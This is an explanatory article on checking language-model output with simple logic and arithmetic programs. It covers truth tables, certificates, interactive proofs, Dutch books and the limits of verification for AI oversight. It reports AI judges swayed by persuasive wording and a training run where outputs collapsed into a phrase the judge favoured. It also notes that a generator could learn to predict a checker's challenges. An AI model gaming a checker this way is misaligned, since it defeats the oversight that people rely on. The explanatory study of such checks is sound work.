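# Training AI to produce mutually consistent statements that simple logic or arithmetic can check

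## How a model can propose statements and a simple program check them

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on what came before. Training adjusts the billions of numbers that its behaviour depends on, first so that it predicts existing text well, and later so that it does more of what its developers want. These models are sometimes wrong, and their fluent writing makes the errors hard to spot. One response is to pair the model with a second program that contains no AI, only a few fixed rules of logic or arithmetic. The model, called the generator, proposes statements, reasoning steps, proofs or probabilities, and the second program, called the checker, accepts or rejects them.

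The work is split between a generator and a checker because finding an answer is a different job from checking one. A generator can search through far more candidate explanations or formulas than people could ever read. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting bottleneck in science, where AI now proposes hypotheses faster than experts can examine them. It also reviews AI-Descartes, a system that splits the work this way. The system's generator, which is a formula search rather than a language model, looks for equations that fit experimental data. A theorem prover, which derives conclusions from axioms, then measures how far each equation lies from what the background theory implies. An equation that fits the data but conflicts with the theory ranks lower.

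A checker can also help to train the generator. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys an arrangement in which the model produces several answers to one question and the checker gives each a reward of 1 for acceptance or 0 for rejection. The training procedure scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the standard deviation. If the checker accepts one answer out of four, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the accepted answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or roughly +1.7, and the other three score about −0.6 each. The procedure then adjusts the model so that answers like the accepted one become more likely. If all four get the same verdict, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The scores depend on the checker's verdicts, not on whether the answers are true, so the procedure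 amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

In most of that work, the checker uses a label, a correct answer that someone has supplied. A checker that tests only whether statements are consistent with each other needs no label, so it can work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

A model can make its output easier to check by attaching a certificate, which *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, describes as an easy-to-verify proof that comes with each output. For example, a program given the factors 89 and 97 can confirm with one multiplication that 8,633 is not prime, without having to search for a divisor.

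How far to trust a checker depends on its soundness and completeness. Soundness means that it does not accept false claims, or does so only with a small stated probability. Completeness means that every true claim of the intended kind has some certificate the checker accepts. Neither property is much use alone, since a program can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organizer who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks at least one, then checking one requirement at random finds a violation with probability at least 1/20, and checking all 20 is certain to find one, whatever the model has written to defend the schedule.

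### Four statements about a library

Suppose someone asks a language model about the local library and it produces four statements:

- A: Today is Sunday.
- B: If today is Sunday, the library is closed.
- C: The library is open.
- D: If today is not Sunday, the library is open.

Before a logic program can work on these sentences, a person or another program must translate them into a logical language, a step called formalization. S can stand for "today is Sunday" and O for "the library is open". A then becomes S, B becomes "if S then not O", C becomes O, and D becomes "if not S then O". Even in this small example, the translator has assumed that "closed" means "not open" and that all four sentences concern the same moment.

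The checker lists every combination of true and false for S and O, and works out whether each statement is true under each combination. By the usual convention, an "if" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false.

| S (Sunday) | O (open) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | **false** | true | true |
| true | false | true | true | **false** | true |
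| false | true | **false** | true | true | true |
| false | false | **false** | true | **false** | **false** |

A set of statements is consistent if at least one row makes all of them true. No row does that for all four, so the checker rejects the set. A, B and C are never all true in the same row. Removing any one of them leaves a consistent set, since A, C and D are all true in the top row, A, B and D in the second, and B, C and D in the third. Every pair is also consistent, so a checker that compared statements only two at a time would accept all four.

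The table shows that statements conflict, but not which of them are false. In the Open Logic Project's *Other logical notions*, a chapter of the textbook *forall x*, Magnus, Button and colleagues (2025) make the same point about two claims, that Jane's only brother is shorter than her and that he is taller. Logic shows that the claims cannot both be true, but it cannot show which one is, if either.

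Checking arithmetic works the same way. Suppose the model also states that the library lent 40 books in the morning, 35 in the afternoon and 80 over the whole day. The checker adds 40 and 35, gets 75, and rejects the set. The total of 80 conflicts with the other two figures together but not with either alone, since 40 books in the morning and 40 in the afternoon would make 80. Changing the total to 75, the afternoon figure to 40 or the morning figure to 45 would each make the set consistent, and the arithmetic doesn't show which of these changes is right.

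Suppose today is Tuesday and the library is shut all day for repairs. This is the bottom row of the table, where A, C and D are all false, but the checker accepts them because they are consistent with each other. It also accepts the numbers 40, 35 and 75, even though the library lent nothing that day. A generator rewarded only for consistency would receive the full reward in both cases. Keeping as many statements as possible does not help either, because each of the three largest consistent sets contains at least two false statements, while the set containing only B has none.

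### Consistency, validity and truth

People easily confuse three different questions: whether statements could all be true together, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and whether the premises are true. This is partly because they use the word "logical" for all three in ordinary speech.

In the Open Logic Project's *The scope of logic*, Magnus and colleagues define an argument as valid if there is no case where its premises are all true and its conclusion is not. Validity can be tested by searching the truth table for a row with true premises and a false conclusion, as Skillful Reasoning's *Properties of Arguments* also explains. A and B imply that the library is closed, because both are true only in the second row, where O is false. B and "the library is closed" do not imply that today is Sunday, because the bottom row is a counterexample. A truth table can therefore check both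 consistency and validity, since a conclusion follows from some premises exactly when the premises and the denial of the conclusion are inconsistent.

A valid argument can have a false conclusion. Magnus and colleagues give this example: oranges are either fruit or musical instruments; oranges are not fruit; therefore oranges are musical instruments. An argument can also be invalid even though every sentence in it is true, as in their example that London is in England and Beijing is in China, therefore Paris is in France. Logic textbooks call an argument "sound" when it is valid and its premises are true. Soundness means something different for a checker, so a sound checker of validity can accept the argument about oranges even though that argument is not sound.

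A program that checks reasoning steps also needs to test whether the premises are consistent. If the premises contradict one another, no case makes them all true, so no counterexample can exist and every conclusion counts as valid. For example, a generator could validly derive from A, B and C together that the library is on the Moon. The consistency test excludes only premises that cannot all be true together, so false premises can still pass if they are consistent.

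Another test compares the final answer with a label, but it can miss bad reasoning. Cornelio and colleagues note that models sometimes reach correct answers through incorrect steps, and a checker that compares only the final answer still rewards them.

### Why the checker is not another AI

The obvious alternative to a simple program is a second language model that reads the first one's output and judges it. An AI judge can read ordinary prose, so nobody has to formalize the statements, and it knows enough about the world to doubt a false claim such as "oranges are musical instruments". Fixed programs can be too literal. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of widely used mathematics checkers in which four configurations accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the correct one but written differently.

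The first argument against AI judges is that they often accept wrong answers. In the same survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. One exception was a model trained to score answers, which accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

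AI judges also respond to how an answer sounds. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 of them, and all were prone to give inflated scores to wrong mathematical solutions that contained persuasive language. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which concerns questions about images, ordinary plausible explanations shifted verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did. Training makes the weakness worse because it reinforces whatever earns reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's outputs collapsed into the phrase "Thought Process:", an opener that the judge tended to approve. For this reason, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained its model on reasoning tasks with fixed rules instead of learned reward models. Persuasive wording also has no effect on the result of a truth-table check.

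A judge may share the generator's errors even when nobody is trying to persuade it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are equivalent to about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent judges. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Their majority verdict was right 72% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, but differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap. The nine models are no longer the strongest available, but newer ones may not be more independent.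 *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models have more errors in common.

Consistency checks catch some of the errors that models share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) illustrates this with pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both has certainly made a mistake, and no label is needed to prove it. In the paper's example, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the check finds a contradiction. In the other 4, both reject the true claim. Each model's verdicts are then consistent and the two models agree, so these errors can't be distinguished from correct answers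 without a label.

A fixed checker can't be persuaded and doesn't share the generator's reasoning habits, but it can check only what someone has formalized. Gupta and Joshi stress that Lean, a program that tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules, certifies only the formal statement. That statement may not express the intended problem, and if a language model does the translation, it can reintroduce AI errors. Outside mathematics, there may be little formal structure to translate into, since the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms, as Cornelio and colleagues observe. Fixed programs also have bugs. One checker in the survey accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or larger, though a person can find that rule in the code and remove it.

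### What it means for the checker to be weaker

Descriptions of these systems often call the checker weaker than the generator, and the word has three meanings that come apart in practice.

Checking a proposed answer can take less computing time than finding one. The library table had two letters and four rows, but each further letter doubles the number of rows, and 30 letters give more than a billion. A generator that finds one row making every statement true can supply that row as a certificate, and the checker need only evaluate the statements once. (No single row can certify that a set is inconsistent, which is a harder problem.) *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (2012) gives the purpose of such schemes as letting the checker use far fewer resources than solving the problem from scratch. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes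 a classical model in which the party that finds the certificate may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, while the checker's time may grow only as a fixed power of that size.

A checker can also be weaker because it has less knowledge. The program that checked the library statements contained no facts about libraries or calendars. More computing time would not have changed its verdict on A, C and D, because it lacked the information that today is Tuesday. Human reviewers also lack knowledge, though less severely, and Zhang and colleagues list knowledge, attention and time among the limits on what a person can verify. The conference organizer in their example can still do the check because comparing two entries against fixed records takes almost no expertise.

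A checker can also be simpler than the model in the sense that it is less able to find answers. For example, a program that can multiply can check a proposed factorization even if it can't find the factors itself. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the generator must produce the whole proof and the checker examines one step at a time. It also warns that a checker that is itself a language model may reject good arguments and accept bad ones when the subject is near the limit of the model's competence. The proof checker Lean doesn't have this limit, because it applies the same rules to every step, whether the proof is for a textbook exercise or a theorem that nobody had proved before.

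## What theory says a weak checker can establish

A row of the library table that makes every statement true is a certificate that the statements are consistent. Such a row is a satisfying assignment, and the problem of deciding whether one exists is satisfiability, or SAT. SAT is in NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

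A certificate of inconsistency has to rule out every row of the table. It is usually a refutation, a chain of steps that ends in a contradiction. One simple rule for the steps is resolution, which lets us conclude "q or r" from "p or q" and "not p or r". In the library example, statement B amounts to "not S or not O". Statement A is S, so combining the two gives "not O". This contradicts statement C, which is O. The checker can confirm these two steps without building a table.

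Some refutations are much longer. For example, a set of statements might put ten pigeons into nine holes, with no two pigeons sharing. The inconsistency is obvious by counting, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that refutations of such statements by resolution grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. Stronger rules that allow new letters as abbreviations make these refutations short again. Nobody has found rules that give a short refutation for every inconsistent set.

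Consistency is therefore easier to certify than validity, which requires a proof that the premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true. The shortest such proof may be too long to write down, in which case a checker with limited time will reject some valid arguments.

### Checking answers from an untrusted program

A checker can sometimes verify an answer without a written certificate by asking the program further questions. Blum and Kannan (1989) introduced program checkers, which test a program's answer on one input, in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. The checker may use randomness and run the program on other inputs of its choice. It must almost always accept if the program is right on every input, and almost always reject if the answer being tested is wrong. If that answer is right but the program is wrong on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject, so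 acceptance is evidence that the one answer is right, not that the whole program is.

One example checks a program that decides whether two networks of dots and lines can be made identical by relabelling the dots. If the program answers yes, the checker uses further questions to extract the relabelling, then compares the networks line by line. If the program answers no, the checker tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks, scrambles its labels, and asks whether the result matches the first network. If the networks do differ, a correct program gets this right every time. If they are the same apart from their labels, the scrambled copy could equally have come from either one, so the program can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

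Rūsiņš Freivalds's test, which Zhang and colleagues use as an example, is simpler still. It checks a claim that A times B equals C, where all three are matrices (here, square tables of numbers). The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A times (B times r) with C times r. If C is wrong, each run detects the error with probability at least 1/2. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, multiplying A by B with the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while one run of the test takes about three million.

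George Necula's proof-carrying code, from the late 1990s, extends this kind of checking from answers to programs received from an untrusted sender. The receiving computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only its own part of the memory. The sender supplies the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. From the program's instructions, the receiver works out a logical formula that is true only if the program is safe, then checks that the proof establishes it. If someone tampers with the program in transit, either the proof no longer fits or the altered program is still safe. The receiver doesn't need to trust the sender or know how the sender found the proof. A program that obeys the policy may still do its job badly, since the proof covers only what the policy mentions.

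Proof checkers such as Lean are divided in a similar way. Large, complicated parts of the software search for proofs, and people or language models can too. A small core, called the kernel, then checks every step of whatever they find against the rules. A bug in the search code can stop someone from finding a proof, but it can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. This is why mathematicians could accept AI proofs of famous conjectures in 2026 before understanding them, though they still had to trust the kernel, the axioms and the formal wording of the theorem.

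### Interactive proofs and the sum-check protocol

An interactive proof is a conversation in which the checker's questions are unpredictable. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the standard definition. The checker runs in polynomial time and can make random choices, while the generator (the "prover", in this literature) may have unlimited computing power. Soundness has to hold against every strategy the generator might use. These results are interesting for AI because the guarantee doesn't depend on the generator's goals or ability.

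The best-known technique is the sum-check protocol, which checks a claim about the sum of many values. Take g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy, and do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The generator claims that the values of g add up to 7 when x and y each range over 0 and 1. (The four values are 0, 0, 2 and 5, so the claim is true.) The conversation goes as follows:

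1. The generator sends 7X, claiming that it equals g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). The checker adds the values of 7X at X = 0 and X = 1, and gets 0 + 7 = 7, as it should.
2. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100, here 10, and sends it. Since 7X is 70 at X = 10, the generator is now committed to the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 70.
3. The generator sends 20 + 30Y, claiming that it equals g(10, Y). Its values at 0 and 1 are 20 and 50, which add up to 70.
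4. The checker picks another random number, here 4. The value of 20 + 30Y at Y = 4 is 140, or 39 modulo 101.
5. The checker computes g(10, 4) for itself. It is 20 + 120 = 140, again 39, so the checker accepts.

Now suppose the generator claims that the sum is 8. It can't send 7X, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 7. It might send 8X, which passes the first test. But two different straight lines meet in at most one point, even in arithmetic modulo 101, and 8X agrees with the true 7X only at X = 0. Unless the checker picks 0, the generator is left with another false claim to prove. After the challenge 10, it must claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) is 80. It could send 20 + 40Y, which adds up correctly, but at the challenge 4 this gives 180, or 79 modulo 101. The checker computes g(10, 4) as 39 and rejects.

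The generator has at most a 1 in 101 chance of avoiding detection in each round, so the checker accepts a false sum with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. In general, the bound is the number of variables times the highest power of any variable, divided by the modulus. A 20-digit modulus makes the error probability negligible.

The order of the messages is essential, because a generator that knew in advance that the first challenge would be 10 could send 59 + 92X. Modulo 101, this line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 8 and its value at 10 is 70, so the generator could tell one lie and answer honestly from then on. A checker therefore gives no protection if its challenges are predictable, and training might well teach a generator to predict them.

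The checker could add up the four values itself when there are two variables, but 30 variables give more than a billion values. The protocol then still takes only 30 short rounds and one evaluation of g, though the generator may have to compute the full sum. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum later built "doubly efficient" proofs for a broad class of computations, in which an honest generator needs only polynomial time and the checker needs much less.

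The same method can show that statements are inconsistent. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "and" becomes multiplication, and "not p" becomes 1 − p. Statements A, B and C then combine into S × (1 − SO) × O, or SO − S²O², which equals 1 in rows where all three are true and 0 in the others. Its sum over the table counts the rows that make all three true, so a sum of 0 means the statements are inconsistent. The generator's first message is S − S², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0. Two different quadratic curves can meet at two points, so the bound doubles to 4/101. For larger sets, the modulus must also exceed the number of rows, because a count equal to the modulus would reduce to 0.

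A short conversation can replace an enormous refutation if the checker accepts a small chance of error. Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that a checker can use such conversations to verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long that takes.

### When the answer depends on people or a database

In the last step of sum-check, the checker evaluated g at (10, 4), a point outside the table. It could do this because g was a formula. If part of g were instead a reviewer's verdict on clause 0 or clause 1 of a contract, the reviewer could answer about those two clauses but not about clause 10, which doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues call such a source of answers an oracle, a black box that anyone can query but nobody can write out as a formula. Their examples include human judgment and the web. A proof relativizes if it still works when both sides can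 consult an oracle, and sum-check does not relativize. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which regards relativizing as a requirement for any interactive proof meant for AI safety.

Some computations can't be checked with much less work than repeating them, whatever protocol the checker uses. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves this for some computations that consult a random oracle, which gives an unrelated random answer to each new question. The number of questions the checker must ask the oracle grows in proportion to the number of steps in the computation. This holds even if the checker can converse with the generator and the generator's computing power is limited.

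If a procedure asks reviewers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yes answers is even, one false answer flips the result. A checker that repeats 100 of the questions, chosen at random, has a 90% chance of missing the false answer.

Debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides in front of the checker, still works when the computation queries an oracle. But it needs two models of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful, and Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic. They instead keep a single generator and require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their simplest protocol for ε-robust computations works as follows.

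The generator runs the whole computation and lists every question it sends to the oracle, along with the answer. It sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which lets it reveal any entry later but not change one unnoticed. It then uses a brief exchange that Joe Kilian devised in 1992 to prove that it has a list with this fingerprint and that the computation gives the claimed output when run on the answers in that list. Finally, the checker picks 2/ε entries at random, has the generator reveal them, and sends the same questions to the oracle.

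The checker samples 2/ε of the answers. If more than a fraction ε of all the answers are false, the chance that every sampled answer is correct is at most (1 − ε) raised to the power 2/ε, which is below 1/e², or about 13.5%. If fewer are false, robustness guarantees that the output is still correct. For ε = 1%, the checker asks 200 questions, whether the generator asked ten thousand or ten million. Asking 600 reduces the chance of missing every false answer to about 0.25%. The guarantee holds only against generators that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that is sound against unlimited computing power, but it requires more work from the checker, and more questions when later questions depend on earlier answers.

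A further protocol works for oracles that are low-degree polynomials and needs only one question, at a random point. A database can be extended into such a polynomial, so this protocol might work better when the oracle is a set of records than when it is a person. However, something trustworthy still has to evaluate the polynomial at that point.

How much this achieves depends on whether real tasks are robust. The definition requires robustness on every input, so even a majority vote fails unless something rules out close results, because a few changed answers would reverse a vote of 501 to 499. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people. That helps with scattered mistakes, but much less with shared misconceptions. A spot check can't detect a shared misconception, because the checker compares the generator's list with what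 people answer, and the mistaken answers match. The protocol then establishes that the output follows from human judgment, whether or not that judgment is correct. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK institute, identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate too.

People also make mistakes when they do the checking, and Zhang and colleagues analyse this case. Their protocol rejects a claim at the first failed check, so each additional check gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. Suppose the organizer with 20 scheduling requirements never overlooks a conflict but wrongly sees one in 1% of the good entries. Checking all 20 would reject about 18% of conflict-free schedules. Smaller checks can still help if they are sufficiently easier to do. In Zhang and colleagues' matrix example, which uses assumed figures for mental effort, five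 rounds of a randomized test met the targets for both kinds of error, but multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort did not.

Chen and colleagues have not yet tried their protocols on real oversight tasks. They also assume the checker has a description of the computation and lacks only the resources to run it. They leave the problem open for tasks that nobody knows how to write down as a procedure.

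### What consistency checking costs

Without a certificate, a checker has to search for a satisfying assignment itself. SAT is NP-complete, so a program can translate any problem in NP into SAT in polynomial time. This is true even of 3-SAT, where each statement is an "or" of three letters or their negations. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, so such a method would prove that P equals NP, which is still an open question.

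Until October 2026, many researchers relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that, under this hypothesis, every method for 3-SAT needs time at least 2ᶜⁿ, where n is the number of letters and c is a fixed number above zero. A faster method might lower c, but the exponent would always grow in proportion to n. Under a "strong" version, the best possible time gets arbitrarily close to the 2ⁿ of a full truth table as the statements get longer.

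Both versions are false. An OpenAI model found a method whose running time, ignoring a polynomial factor, is 2 raised to a power proportional to n × log log n / √(log n), and that power grows more slowly than n. The method works for any fixed statement length and also counts the satisfying assignments. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports a similar result. An internal Claude model had found the core of it on October 16 with no human input. Both companies formalized their proofs in Lean. OpenAI's Lean theorem has a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but Szeider checked the formal wording in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it correctly states the intended result.

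Consistency checkers gain nothing practical from this yet. Even ignoring the constant hidden in "proportional to", the exponent for a million letters would be about 97% of n (with logarithms to base 2). Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own settings that the version with the best bound remains an exhaustive search until the number of letters and statements reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, while the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Ordinary solvers remain the practical choice. They check many large sets of statements quickly by exploiting patterns in them, but get stuck on others.

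The theory changes because researchers can no longer cite the hypothesis to argue that a consistency check must take time exponential in the number of letters. Many proofs that other problems are hard also relied on the hypothesis. Those proofs no longer establish their conclusions, though Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that the conclusions may still be true. The new method counts solutions and can return zero, so the faster bound covers inconsistent sets as well as consistent ones.

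It doesn't cover everything in NP, because translating other problems into 3-SAT can add so many letters that the gain disappears. One of Fortnow's examples is Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some numbers on a list add up to a given total. A checker faces this problem if a model states the day's total of books lent and lists the size of every batch, but doesn't indicate which batches went out. The best methods still take roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps for n batches. If the model names the batches that went out, the checker only has to add them up.

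Certificates therefore remain as useful as they were before October. They would become much less useful if someone proved that P equals NP by giving a practical algorithm, because the checker could then find satisfying assignments and short proofs itself.

### What no fixed checker can prove

More computing power wouldn't remove every limit. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent formal theory can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. The theorem applies to the rules that a proof checker such as Lean relies on, but not to a truth table for four statements about a library, where the checker can go through every row. A proof in Lean that Lean's rules are consistent would give no reason to trust them anyway, because inconsistent rules would prove that too. Mathematicians can prove consistency from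 stronger assumptions, as Mario Carneiro did for an earlier version of Lean in 2019, but those assumptions need the same trust.

A related limit applies to first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists" to the logic of the library table. Every inconsistent set of first-order statements has a finite refutation, but no program can confirm the consistency of every consistent set, because some are true only in infinite situations that no finite table can describe. Inconsistency is therefore easier to certify than consistency in first-order logic, which is the reverse of SAT.

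Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, tries to derive a limit specific to verifying AI safety. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a random-looking string has high complexity. In Hasan's set-up, a string records an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should obey. The theorem is that, for any sound theory and any large enough number n, the theory can't prove, for any particular string, that the string both complies with the policy and has complexity above n.

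To see why, suppose the theory could. A short program could then search all possible proofs until it found one of this form, and print the string that the proof is about. The program needs to contain only the rules of the theory and the number n, which takes about log n symbols to write. For large n, the program is much shorter than n, which contradicts the proof that the string it prints has no program that short.

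From this, Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given level of complexity. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem only rules out proving compliance and high complexity together. The theory fails because it can't prove the high complexity, a limit Gregory Chaitin had already shown in the 1970s. For example, if the policy is that a string must end in 0, half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's condition that compliant cases be plentiful. A checker can certify every one of them by looking at the last symbol. A checker can also certify every compliant case in one of Hasan's own examples, a minimum stopping distance for a car, if the check only compares numbers in a finite record.

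For some policies, no sound verifier can certify every compliant program. One example is the policy that a program must never reach a certain forbidden instruction, however long it runs. If a sound verifier could certify every program that complies, anyone could find out whether a given program reaches the instruction by running it and searching for its certificate at the same time. Eventually, either the program would reach the instruction or the search would find a certificate. But Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no method can settle this question for every program.

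Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof to each case so that the verifier doesn't have to search for one. This doesn't help with cases that the theory can't prove.

### Acting only on what the system can prove

A common reply to these limits is that a system doesn't need to certify every safe action, because its designers can require it to act only when it has a proof that the action is safe. Incompleteness then makes the system refuse some safe actions, but never makes the checker approve an unsafe one. The reply is correct as far as the logic goes, because Gödel's and Turing's theorems rule out only completeness.

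Requiring a proof may also rule out few useful actions when the generator has many to choose from. A model that writes programs can use only loops with a fixed number of repetitions and omit the forbidden instruction, which keeps the proof short. The rule would reject a program that reaches the instruction only if it finds a counterexample to some unproved conjecture, but such programs are rarely needed. Long proofs are probably a more common obstacle than unprovable claims, since a system with a deadline must refuse any action whose proof it can't find in time.

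Refusing an unproven action must also be safe. Rejecting a program does no harm because nobody runs it, but a car is still moving when it has no proof that any manoeuvre is safe. Its designers therefore need a fallback, such as braking gently in its lane, and a proof that the fallback is safe from every state the car can reach. If it isn't, the rule has to keep the car out of states from which it has no provably safe way to continue.

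A different difficulty arises if the system may replace its own checker. Suppose the new checker would use the same theory, and before installing it the system must prove that every action the new checker approves will be safe. If the theory were inconsistent, the new checker could approve anything, including actions the theory shows to be unsafe. The proof would therefore amount to a proof of the theory's own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The system can still prove that a checker with a weaker theory is safe, but each replacement would then be weaker than the last. To avoid that, people have to approve the new checker on grounds that the system can't prove.

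A proof about a car starts from a record of where the car is and what surrounds it. If a sensor has missed a pedestrian, the system can prove from its record that driving on is safe, and every step of the proof will pass the check.

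## What theory says consistency does and does not show

A car's record of its surroundings would be more informative if it gave a probability that someone is in the road instead of a yes or no. Language models can attach probabilities to their statements too, and a fixed program can check whether those probabilities are coherent, meaning that they jointly obey the laws of probability. For the library table, it must be possible to give each row a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1, so that every statement's probability equals the total weight of the rows where it is true. Consistency is the special case in which every statement has probability 1.

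### Betting against a set of probabilities

Suppose a model gives "rain tomorrow" a probability of 0.7 and "no rain tomorrow" a probability of 0.5. We can treat each probability as the price at which the model will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A bettor sells the model both tickets for a total of 1.2. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor pays out 1 and keeps 0.2 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees someone a loss at their own stated probabilities is called a Dutch book.

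Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it. If the probabilities are coherent, every bet has an average profit of zero under the row weights, so no combination of bets can make a profit in every row. The converse matters more for checking, because it means that if no Dutch book exists against a model's answers, no further test of those answers can show them to be incoherent (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). Like a consistency check, the Dutch book test needs no labels.

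A checker can find the best Dutch book by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity when all the formulas involve only sums and fixed multiples of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the stakes b₁ to bₙ, one for each statement, with negative stakes for tickets that the bettor sells. If statement i has probability pᵢ, and vᵢ is 1 in rows where the statement is true and 0 elsewhere, the bettor's profit in a row is

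b₁(v₁ − p₁) + b₂(v₂ − p₂) + … + bₙ(vₙ − pₙ).

The linear program chooses stakes to maximize the smallest profit in any row, with the sizes of the stakes adding up to at most 1. Without that limit, doubling every stake would double the profit, which is why *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test. With the limit, the bettor in the rain example sells half of each ticket, takes in 0.6, pays out 0.5 and keeps 0.1.

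The nearest coherent pair to 0.7 and 0.5 is 0.6 and 0.4, which changes each probability by 0.1, the same amount as the profit. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) prove in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that the largest guaranteed profit always equals the distance to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest change in any one probability. They use this number to measure how incoherent language models are.

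The proof treats betting as a game in which the bettor chooses stakes and an opponent chooses a coherent set of probabilities, q. The bettor's score is the average profit if q were correct. If the bettor moves first, the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the row where the bets do worst, so the score is the guaranteed profit. If the opponent moves first, the bettor does best by putting the whole stake on the statement where q and p differ most, so the score is that difference. The opponent therefore picks the coherent set nearest to p, meaning the q whose largest difference from p is as small as possible. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves does not change the score in games of this kind, so the guaranteed profit equals the distance from p to the nearest coherent set.

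Coherence also requires that if a conclusion follows from some premises, the doubt about it (one minus its probability) can't exceed the sum of the doubts about the premises. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, traces this result to work by Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams in the 1960s and 1970s. If ten premises each have probability 0.95, the conclusion must have probability at least 0.5. A checker would reject 0.3 but accept 0.5, so a valid argument from ten fairly safe premises may establish very little.

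### What it costs to check coherence

The linear program needs one constraint for each row of the table and runs in time polynomial in the number of rows and statements. This is manageable for the rain example, but the number of rows can double with each new propositional letter. For arbitrary logical formulas, checking coherence is NP-complete. It is at least as hard as SAT because giving every statement in a set probability 1 is coherent exactly when the statements can all be true together.

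Coherent probabilities have short certificates. For n statements, the generator can list at most n + 1 truth-table rows with their weights, and the checker only has to add up the weights. Incoherence is harder to certify. A Dutch book is a short list of stakes, but the checker may have to go through an enormous number of rows to confirm that the bets make money in every one.

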